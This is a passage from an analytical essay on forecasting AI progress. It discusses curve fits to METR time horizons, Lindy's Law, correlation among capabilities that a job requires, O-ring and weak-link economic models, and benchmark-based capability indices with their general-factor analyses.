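$$f(x) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right),$$

and the growth rate, which is the slope of $\log f$, is about $k - x/\alpha$. That is roughly the number of components that have not yet levelled off. With five components the rate falls from 5 to 4, 3, 2 and 1, and then to almost nothing.

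The theorem therefore supports a plateau only if no new component arrives. It also implies a growth rate that falls from the start, but METR's doubling times have become shorter. The fitted model can produce a speed-up because reasoning enters as one plus a sigmoid and switches on partway through the record. So the argument depends much more on whether another component as useful as reasoning will arrive than on the mathematics of stacked sigmoids. Ge and colleagues say this too, and leave the question to people who know the field.

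### How good was the fit?

Ge and colleagues compare the curves by mean squared error, the average squared gap between a curve and the measured horizons. A lower error means a closer fit.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoid | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

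This scoring favours the single sigmoid, which seems to win easily. It measures errors in raw minutes, so the early models hardly affect the result. A curve that gave GPT-2 a time horizon of 200 seconds instead of two would be wrong by a factor of 100, but its squared error would be only about 11. A 10% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes gives a squared error of 188. A curve therefore scores well if it passes close to the last few models, whose horizons happened to lie almost on a straight line.

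METR fits its line to the logarithms, where a factor of two counts the same in 2019 as in 2025, so the line minimises a different kind of error from the one used in the table. The single sigmoid also has three adjustable numbers, while METR's line has two, and the base-and-reasoning model has more. The paper concedes that the comparison is unfair for these reasons. It uses only 15 points and holds back no newer models for testing, so it shows that a sigmoid can fit the record, but not that a sigmoid is more likely than an exponential.

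METR had rejected a logistic curve because it saw no sign that growth was slowing. It added that when only the left side of the curve is visible, small changes in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The second objection is stronger, but it also limits what METR's own line can show, because the data can't rule out a ceiling if they can't locate one.

### What the next models scored

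Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed the single sigmoid's ceiling when the paper appeared. METR had added the model to the chart on 19 December 2025, with a time horizon of about five hours, but it isn't among the paper's 15 models. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected time horizon is about three times the ceiling. In his reply at Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranks the paper first in a mock hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids and reproduces a chart that shows the next model far above the Wharton curve.

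The hall of fame is a little unfair to the paper, which was explicitly not meant as a rigorous forecast. But the paper did claim that the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term, and that claim looks worse now than when it was published.

The failure is evidence against one curve with one ceiling, and much weaker evidence against a plateau in general. Suppose that in early 2026 someone gave a 20% chance to a ceiling of about four hours, 40% to a sigmoid with a much later inflection point, and 40% to ten more years of exponential growth. A 12-hour time horizon rules out the four-hour ceiling and leaves the other two at 50% each, because both imply continued growth in 2026. The result should make people more suspicious of inflection points estimated from the latest few data points, but it is no new reason to prefer an exponential over a later sigmoid.

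The base-and-reasoning model has not clearly failed. Its projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and flattens afterwards, just when time horizons were becoming too long for the old suite to measure. Once both sigmoids have passed their inflection points, each part can at most double again, so the model predicts that the time horizon will never reach four times its fitted June 2026 level. The seven-month trend crosses that limit in August 2027. METR's November finding that some capabilities are still growing exponentially is mild evidence against the model, because only a few months have passed.

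### How long should a trend last if nobody understands it?

Alexander assumes by default that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has, a rule known as Lindy's Law. He dates the present era of AI from 2019, so he expects it to last about seven more years. He calculates a 22% chance that it will last less than two more.

The rule follows from one assumption, which is that the observer has arrived at a random point in the trend's life. Suppose the trend has lasted $t$ years. It will last at least $s$ more only if the observer arrived within the first $t/(t+s)$ of its total life, and for a random arrival the chance of that is

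$$P(\text{at least } s \text{ more years}) = \frac{t}{t+s}.$$

With $t = 7$ and $s = 2$, the probability that the trend continues is 78%, which leaves Alexander's 22% for a change. With $s = 10$, the probability that it continues is 41%, so the rule he uses against people who predict a plateau also implies that the trend will more likely than not change within ten years.

The answer also depends on when the trend began. Alexander says the trend's age should be counted from its last change of shape, but the rule doesn't determine whether the speed-up in 2024 was such a change. If it was, the current trend is about three years old, and its chance of lasting another ten years falls to 23%. If the whole period since 2019 is one trend with some noise, the chance stays at 41%.

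The 59% chance that the trend will break covers both speed-ups and slowdowns, so it is not the chance of a plateau. The 2024 speed-up, for example, would have counted as a break in the seven-month trend. AI's help with AI research could cause another speed-up, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a METR estimate that Anthropic's models are now improving almost twice as fast as before October 2025.

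Lindy's Law also assumes that we are observing the trend at a random point in its life, which is doubtful. People started paying attention to METR's chart because growth had been fast and regular, and trends may attract attention at a special point in their lives. The rule is still a useful check on overconfidence. Someone who is 95% sure that the trend will end within two years, or 95% sure that it will last another ten, should be able to explain what they know that the rule doesn't take into account.

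### Whether longer tasks follow the same line

All these forecasts treat each doubling of task length as an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, published in October 2026 by the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, tests this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, with the AI systems as the students and the tasks as the questions.

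METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian replace the straight line with a flexible curve that can only rise or stay level. Their fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so for an AI, a typical 30-minute task in the suite is hardly more difficult than a typical 2-minute one. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

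They tested the new curve by fitting it to some families of tasks and predicting results on the others. It beat METR's approach on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems there is too little evidence to show a difference.

In their re-analysis, Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth so far. They also plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, their chart was almost identical to METR's. The flat stretch is therefore unlikely to explain the speed-up since 2024.

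But this result also shows that extrapolating the time horizon requires assuming both that ability will keep rising at a steady rate and that each doubling of task length will keep adding the same amount of difficulty. The suite supports the second assumption only for tasks of up to about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it holds for longer tasks, where the curve could become flat again or unusually steep.

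Suppose ability keeps rising at the rate that has doubled the time horizon every seven months, and only the difficulty of tasks longer than 30 hours changes.

| Extra difficulty per doubling of length, beyond 30 hours | Doubling time there | Time horizon in February 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much as now | 3.5 months | 50 million working years |
| Same as now | 7 months | 870 working years |
| Twice as much as now | 14 months | 3.6 working years |

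Long projects may be harder than you would expect from their length, because an early mistake can ruin months of work and the goal often changes along the way. Or they may consist mostly of the same steps as a two-day project, repeated many times, in which case a system that can complete two-day projects may soon complete two-month ones.

METR should be able to measure part of this curve with its new, longer tasks. But at a seven-month doubling time, even a suite with tasks up to three weeks long would cover only about the first two years of a ten-year forecast.

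## The probability that several capabilities arrive together

To forecast whether several capabilities will arrive together, such as all those an accountant's job requires, a forecaster needs to estimate how the capabilities depend on one another as well as how likely each one is. Two people who agree on the probability of each capability can still disagree widely about the probability of getting them all.

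### Ten capabilities with an 80% chance each

Suppose a job needs ten capabilities that AI now lacks, and each has an 80% chance of existing in ten years. If they are independent, meaning that learning one has arrived does not change the odds of the others, the chance of all ten is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If either all ten arrive or none do, perhaps because they all need the same breakthrough, the chance is 80%.

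The truth is probably somewhere in between. A simple model gives each capability a score that combines luck shared by all ten, $Z$, with luck of its own, $\varepsilon_i$:

$$X_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\varepsilon_i.$$

Both kinds of luck follow a standard normal distribution, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two scores. A capability exists in ten years if its score is above −0.84, which happens 80% of the time.

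Let $\rho$ be 0.5. If AI research in general goes about as well as expected ($Z = 0$), each capability has an 88% chance of arriving, and there is a 29% chance that all ten arrive. If research goes one standard deviation better, those figures rise to 99% and 87%. If it goes one standard deviation worse, they fall to 58% and 0.4%. Averaging over all values of $Z$ gives a 38% chance that all ten arrive.

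| | Independent | Shared factor, $\rho = 0.5$ | All or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten arrive | 11% | 38% | 80% |
| At least eight arrive | 68% | 69% | 80% |
| Fewer than five arrive | 0.6% | 11% | 20% |
| At least one arrives | almost 100% | 99% | 80% |
| Expected number | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Standard deviation | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4 |

The expected number of capabilities is eight in every column, because expected values add up regardless of correlation. Correlation makes it more likely that AI will have all ten capabilities, and makes the overall level of AI harder to forecast. Someone who multiplies ten probabilities to argue that whole jobs are safe is assuming independence, and so should also accept that AI will almost certainly be able to do at least half of the ten things.

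In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus, a critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a bet in December 2024 about ten tasks. These range from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, but ten completely separate systems would not count. He gave odds of 10 to 1, which are fair only if he has a 91% chance of winning.

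In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. If the tasks in the bet were independent and equally likely to be achieved, that would imply a probability of about 60% for each task. If AI were certain to achieve either all of them or none, it would imply 17% for each. We can therefore infer little from the forecast about how likely the forecasters thought any single task was.

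Some of the tasks are also much more likely than others. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two, so it must manage at least one of three very hard tasks: a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. Metaculus forecasters were much more confident about some of the others, giving 99% to answering questions about a novel and 90% to converting mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. The Metaculus questions allowed two more years, however.

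### The slowest capability or the fastest

If a job needs several capabilities, AI can't do it until the last of them arrives, but if any one of them would be enough, AI can do it as soon as the first arrives. For example, a company that wants its suppliers' invoices in its ledger might use AI that reads scanned paper, AI that downloads the data from suppliers' websites, or AI that phones the suppliers and asks, so it can start as soon as any of these works.

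The two dates can be far apart. Suppose each of ten missing capabilities has about a 15% chance of arriving in any given year, which gives the same 80% over ten years. The median wait for any one of them is a little over four years. If they arrive independently, the median wait is about five months for the first of the ten and about 17 years for the last. If they all arrive together, both medians are a little over four years.

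Correlation between capabilities makes success more likely when a job needs all of them and less likely when any one will do. If any one of ten capabilities would do, for example, there are ten separate chances of success when they are independent but only one when they are perfectly correlated.

The same capabilities can combine differently for different purposes. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering may not be able to run a bank, but a criminal could use it to hack one.

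### O-rings and weak links

Economists studied jobs that need many things at once long before they applied the idea to AI. The best-known model is from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, and takes its name from the seals that malfunctioned on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and the failure of one type was enough to destroy it. If production takes $n$ tasks, and capital is left aside, expected output is

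$$Y = nB\,q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n,$$

where $B$ is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. Each $q_i$ is the share of the product's value that survives task $i$ on average. A $q$ of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins the product 5% of the time, or one who always reduces its value by 5%. Two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one in this model, because quantity doesn't make up for quality.

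With ten tasks at 95% each, the product keeps 60% of its value, compared with 90% if each task is at 99%. Improving a single task adds more value when the others are already done well. Raising one task from 95% to 99% adds 2.5 percentage points if the other nine are at 95%, and 3.7 points if they are at 99%.

Kremer's formula looks like the one for independent arrivals, but its $q$ measures how well someone performs a task today, while the 80% in the earlier example is the chance that a capability will exist at all. An AI accountant could have every capability it needs and still be useless because small errors accumulate over a hundred steps.

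Kremer's model is strict, and many jobs allow some substitution. Jones (2008), in *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, uses a formula that covers the whole range. For $n$ inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$, it becomes

$$Y = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^{\,\eta}\right)^{1/\eta}.$$

The number $\eta$ sets how easily a strength in one input makes up for a weakness in another. Jones's example is a sock factory, which needs thread, knitting machines, electricity, export licences and protection from theft. Plenty of thread doesn't help without electricity, so $\eta$ should be negative.

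Suppose an AI system scores 100 on nine capabilities and 10 on the last.

| Value of $\eta$ | Kind of average | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Very large and negative | Minimum | 10 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 53 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 79 |
| 1 | Ordinary average | 91 |
| Very large and positive | Maximum | 100 |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied this family of averages to published scores for GPT-5 in ten cognitive domains. The ordinary average was 58%, the geometric mean 16% and the harmonic mean about zero. The low figures come mostly from one domain, the long-term storage of new memories, where GPT-5 scored zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced it with a tiny positive number to get the 16%. Raising that score to 30% would add three points to the ordinary average but more than triple the reported geometric mean.

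The right average depends on the job, so these calculations can't determine it. A system with no long-term memory may be very bad at managing a client relationship but good at checking a tax return. A forecaster has to choose $\eta$ for a particular job, and nobody has measured it for most jobs.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the same kind of formula to ask what automation does to the economy. They assume that tasks are weak links, meaning that even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Take ten equally important tasks with $\eta = -1$, and suppose that machines make the output of $k$ of them infinite while the other tasks stay as they were. Total output then grows by a factor of

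$$\frac{10}{10-k}.$$

Automating one of the ten tasks raises output by 11%, automating five doubles it, and automating nine raises it tenfold. Output remains limited until all ten are automated. The same reasoning explains why *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists, estimates that infinite software would make the economy only about 2% richer.

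Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI follows broad historical patterns, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once machines take over the last tasks holding back output. They call the paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. They estimated past automation partly by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, which is a weak basis for predicting dates decades ahead. The gap between the two futures probably deserves more attention than either date.

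The example with ten tasks leaves out how workers use the time that automation saves them. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model a worker who spreads that time over the remaining tasks and does them better. If five of the ten tasks were automated and the worker's output on each of the others doubled, total output would quadruple instead of doubling. They conclude that indices that add up the share of tasks exposed to AI will overstate how many workers it displaces.

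There is also some evidence that the arrangement of tasks affects how much of a job AI does. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, found that people tend to give AI runs of neighbouring steps. When the steps AI could do were scattered through a job, it did fewer of them. Two jobs with the same number of AI-capable steps can therefore differ a lot in how many AI does.

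Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti assume new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas companies would have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding them back. Coey also suggests modelling AI as a growing supply of digital workers, which could relieve the shortage of human labour. He has not built this alternative model, so it isn't clear how much faster growth would be. But if researchers pursue the slowest capability, it should arrive sooner than its past progress suggests, and the 17-year wait in the earlier example would be shorter.

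### When multiplying probabilities misleads

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplied to about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the case to explain how lists of stages produce forecasts that are too low.

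The correct rule multiplies *conditional* probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier events have happened:

$$P(A_1, \dots, A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1}).$$

In the shared-factor example, the first capability has an 80% chance of arriving. Once it has arrived, the second has an 86% chance, and once nine have arrived, the tenth has a 95% chance, because the earlier arrivals are evidence that AI research has gone well. A forecaster who uses 80% for every capability gets an 11% chance that all ten arrive, instead of 38%.

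When people imagine that earlier steps have succeeded, they find it hard to revise their estimates for later steps far enough. They also tend to avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% for any step can't give ten steps more than a 35% chance of all succeeding, even if each one is nearly certain. A motivated sceptic can always lower the estimate further by adding another step.

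*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that listing many alternative routes to an event can make the event seem too likely. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works. If the true chance of each is 5%, that falls to 40%, and if all ten depend on the same missing invention, it falls to 5%.

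Multiplying probabilities is still valid. In a 1974 passage quoted in Farnam Street's *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Events Bias*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman warned that a complex system can be likely to fail even when each essential part is very reliable. A long list of requirements is a good reason to lower a forecast, provided the forecaster has considered what the requirements have in common.

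AI capabilities may have a great deal in common. Erdil recalls an influential 2013 paper in which Frey and Osborne argued that computers would do relatively well at problems a programmer could specify clearly. If programmers had to write separate rules for each skill, it would make sense to treat the skills as nearly independent. Instead, language models learned to answer questions, write programs and do mathematics through more computing power and better training methods, without anyone writing such rules.

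Even if one general method produces all ten capabilities in the example, however, the last could arrive many years after the first. Erdil himself expects AI to reach human level first on tasks where it has a larger advantage in data and a smaller disadvantage in algorithms. He thinks scientific reasoning may come before perception and movement, which evolution has had much longer to refine.

### Requirements missing from the list

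A list of required capabilities can also be too short. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a supplement to a scenario of very fast AI progress, estimates when AI will be able to do all the coding work at a leading AI company faster and more cheaply than its engineers. One of its models starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to close several remaining gaps, such as handling very large codebases and working without ready-made tests. It assumes that the gap sizes are positively correlated.

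The last gap covers "unknown unknowns". At the 2024 rate of progress, the two named forecasters gave it medians of 5.5 and 3 months, and a team from the forecasting company FutureSearch gave it 14.7 months. Each estimate is between 9% and 20% of the simple sum of that forecaster's medians.

Critics think such allowances are too small. *Comments on AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people are bad at guessing which capabilities a task requires, so they discover more gaps after AI has closed the first ones. A reply says it was usually more obvious that earlier benchmarks were far from the final goal, but concedes that some people once thought chess would require general intelligence. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, seems to share some of this worry. According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, his median from the model was 2028, but he moved it to 2030 to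 account for factors outside the model, a much larger allowance than 5.5 months.

The effect of unlisted requirements also depends on correlation. Suppose the job in the first example needs five more capabilities, each with the same 80% chance. The chance of having the whole set falls from 11% to 3.5% if all 15 are independent, but only from 38% to 32% with the shared factor. Unlisted requirements lower the chance most when they have little to do with the listed ones, as with access to confidential records or the ability to handle physical objects.

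### How to tell which argument is right

The argument about general methods and the argument about missing requirements lead to different predictions, so forecasters could test both. They would list everything they think AI needs for each of several dozen jobs, publish the lists with probabilities and dates, and later compare them with what happened.

If one general method delivers many skills, capabilities that exceed their forecasts should do so together, including those that developers made no special effort to improve. Among jobs for which AI meets at least nine of ten listed requirements by the deadline, it should usually meet all ten. In the earlier example, AI meets all ten in about 68% of such jobs with the shared factor and 29% under independence. The test needs dozens of jobs to distinguish between these rates.

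If the lists are too short, AI will meet every listed requirement for a job and still fail at it, and people will then name new requirements. Researchers can test this by measuring the delay between the arrival of the last listed capability and the first system that does the whole job. Long delays in most jobs would support the critics of short lists, even if all the listed capabilities had arrived at once.

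Existing benchmark scores can give an earlier hint of how strongly capabilities are correlated. But any two skills that improve over time will have correlated scores, even if progress in one doesn't help predict whether the other will arrive earlier or later than expected.

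## Measurements across many AI tasks, in tests and at work

Most AI benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and many within months, so no single benchmark can show a long trend. Researchers have therefore combined dozens of them into a single scale, on which the best models improve at a fairly steady rate. The performance of these models still varies widely between kinds of task, and the first figures from inside AI companies are far less impressive than the test results.

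### How to build a capability index

A teacher can compare pupils who sat different exams if enough other pupils sat both, because the marks of those who sat both show how much harder one exam was. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) compared AI models this way in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They work at Google DeepMind and at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the total if every model had taken every benchmark.

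They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions. An algorithm searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. Only differences between capabilities and difficulties matter, so the researchers set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0. They also set its slope to 1.

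On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula gives them scores of 17% and 93%. With a difficulty of 4 and the same slope, both would score below 1%, too close to tell the models apart. The combined scale avoids this problem by estimating each model's capability mainly from benchmarks that suit its level.

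The capability of the best models rose along a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), even though the fit doesn't use release dates. The single capability number also predicts individual scores fairly well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.71 between predicted and actual scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Some of the misses follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images.

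### Extending the index

Ho and colleagues extended the line by three years, to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. They also fitted a formula that converts capability into METR's time horizon:

$$h = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58} \text{ minutes.}$$

The forecast time horizon for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4, which is closer to 17 weeks of 168 hours (about 2,900 hours) than to 17 weeks of 40 hours (680 hours). If the weeks do have 168 hours, the forecast is equivalent to nearly a year and a half of full-time work.

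They call the forecast naive because it ignores the causes of the trend, which could change if computing power grows more slowly or AI speeds up AI research. They also tested the same method as if forecasting from September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and found that it would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose that date because it was close to the worst case.

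A search of the whole record for a structural break found one in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is a 1.95-fold acceleration, just below the twofold threshold for reporting one. The search also has a high false alarm rate, averaging 38% on simulated data with no acceleration.

Later analyses support the break. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method but changes the units, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, although it warns that the index is very uncertain for models from before 2023. Epoch AI later calculated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In ECI units, the 2025 forecast is about 13 points a year. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in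 August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year, so the forecast has been close so far but may be slightly low.

The speed-up may not extend to all kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. Progress had accelerated on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, and was best described by a separate straight line for reasoning models, two to three times as steep as the line for other models. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

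The three measures that accelerated draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so it is easy to train models by rewarding correct answers. Much of an accountant's work can't be checked this way, so a forecaster has less reason to expect the faster rate there.

Ten more years at 14 points a year would bring the index to about 300. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark, and at 300 all of those scores should be close to their maximum. Forecasting an index of 300 for 2036 therefore means predicting that AI will have saturated every benchmark now in the index. We can't tell from this forecast which harder tasks AI will be able to do by then.

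### How much do the scores have in common?

An index like the ECI makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Researchers measure this with *factor analysis* or the related method of *principal component analysis*. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. If that sum captures most of the variation, the scores have a strong *general factor*, meaning a single underlying quantity that accounts for much of the difference between models.

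The share that it captures depends on how strongly the scores are correlated. If every pair among $K$ tests has a correlation of $r$, the share is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}.$$

With five unrelated tests it is 20%, and with five perfectly correlated tests it is 100%.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. In human intelligence testing, the figure is usually 40–60%. He cites Ilić and Gignac (2024), who found about 66% in a much larger sample of models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75%, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reported about half.

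| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 or later | About 50% |

These percentages depend heavily on which models the researchers include. Shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 3 to 15 because both increase with age, but they are barely correlated among ten-year-olds. Similarly, in a sample that runs from GPT-3.5 to the latest reasoning model, scores on different benchmarks can be correlated because newer models do better on both. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the correlation was almost as high for benchmarks in different subjects as for those in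 the same subject. It warned that a wide range of release dates raises such figures.

When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the share of variation in scores captured by one component fell from 90% to 77%, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.71. So models that are ahead of their time in mathematics also tend to be ahead in coding and science. Model size, like release date, accounts for some of the correlation between tests. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that controlling for size reduced the average correlation between 19 sets of reasoning problems from 0.64 to 0.48.

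Krakauer's title refers to a weakening of the general factor since reasoning models appeared. On four benchmarks, one component captured 92% of the variation between models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% between those released after September 2024. The second group has only four models, which can differ in at most three independent directions, so one component would capture at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. When he added the new models to the older ones, the share fell only from a peak of 95.5% to 93.3%. He acknowledges that the samples are too small to confirm a second factor.

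### What the general factor leaves out

A second component could help forecasters identify which capabilities might develop separately. Epoch AI found one that gave high scores to models that were good at using computers and carrying out long tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Four of the five highest-scoring models at the time were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. The component was only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's well-known focus on coding.

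Krakauer's second component captured 7% of the variation and separated arithmetic word problems and short programs from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. After he subtracted the general factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence that the general factor was masking specialisation, but subtracting a common factor produces negative correlations automatically. With five equally correlated tests, the average afterwards is −0.25 even if there is no specialisation. Better evidence of specialisation is that two correlations stayed clearly positive, one between competition mathematics and science (0.59) and the other between word problems and programming (0.53).

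The number of factors also depends on the scale of the scores. Kearns first found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. When he converted the percentages to log-odds, which stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, that factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns's preferred analysis also adjusts for model size, and he credits this adjustment with removing a factor that mostly reflected size. But the change of scale had already produced almost the same split without the adjustment.

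Earlier studies disagree in a similar way. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single general factor and some smaller connections between particular tests. It cites a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to analyses that don't meet the method's requirements, one of which is a set of tests broad enough to cover the relevant abilities. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI may need a different one.

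*AI Cartography*, which analysed more than 4,000 models, reports substantial measurement noise in leaderboard scores. Noise that affects each test separately makes correlations between tests look weaker than they are, so some of the variation outside the general factor may be error instead of specialised skill.

Together, these studies provide convincing evidence of a strong general factor among existing models, but much weaker evidence for any particular list of separate abilities.

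### Correlated scores and separate arrival dates

Capabilities could arrive years apart even if the general factor explained everything, so that models came in the same order on every benchmark. In Ho and colleagues' formula, two benchmarks with equal slopes and difficulties 1.65 units apart would rank all models identically. With the best models improving by 0.55 units a year, the top score would reach 50% on the harder benchmark three years later than on the easier one.

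Correlation across models also differs from the correlation that matters for joint arrival. In the earlier example with ten capabilities, the correlation of 0.5 meant that if one capability arrived sooner than expected, the others probably would too. Krakauer's 0.71 instead measures whether a model that is unusually good for its date in one subject is also unusually good in another. A company with more computing power than its rivals could lead them in every subject and produce a high correlation, even if progress in accounting was several years behind the original forecast at every company. There is only one history of AI progress, so nobody can observe how often surprises in different subjects go together.

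Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why scores are correlated. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single ability underlies very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that do many things and developers pay for work on each of them. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark data. Claude models' weakness in advanced mathematics and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data are both mild evidence for the contingent world.

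The difference matters a great deal over ten years. In the deep world, AI would probably pick up many skills that nobody had trained for, so a forecaster could be fairly confident about tasks that have no benchmark yet. In the contingent world, progress would stay broad only as long as developers could afford it, and skills with few customers might arrive very late. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that was absent from their training and checking whether the results follow the general factor, but this is difficult because developers seldom disclose what their models have seen.

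### Uneven capabilities

METR has compared time horizons in several domains, including some outside software. It found similar exponential growth across them, though the time horizons differed in length, and it expects time horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If one kind of work has a time horizon 1,000 times shorter than another, it is about ten doublings behind. It therefore lags by a little over three years if both time horizons double every four months, and by almost six years if both double every seven.

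Someone who knew AI's time horizon for software could not have worked out its time horizon for simple computer use. In OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, people succeeded about 73% of the time and typically needed less than two minutes. Epoch AI reported that the best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%, although AI could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read. Newer systems may score higher.

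ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly such a weakness can disappear. It tests players in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules they have to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the test was released in March 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, reported a best AI score of 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, which allows like-for-like comparison. On the same day, it scored 99.9% in another setup, which had features designed by OpenAI to manage what information the model keeps available as it works.

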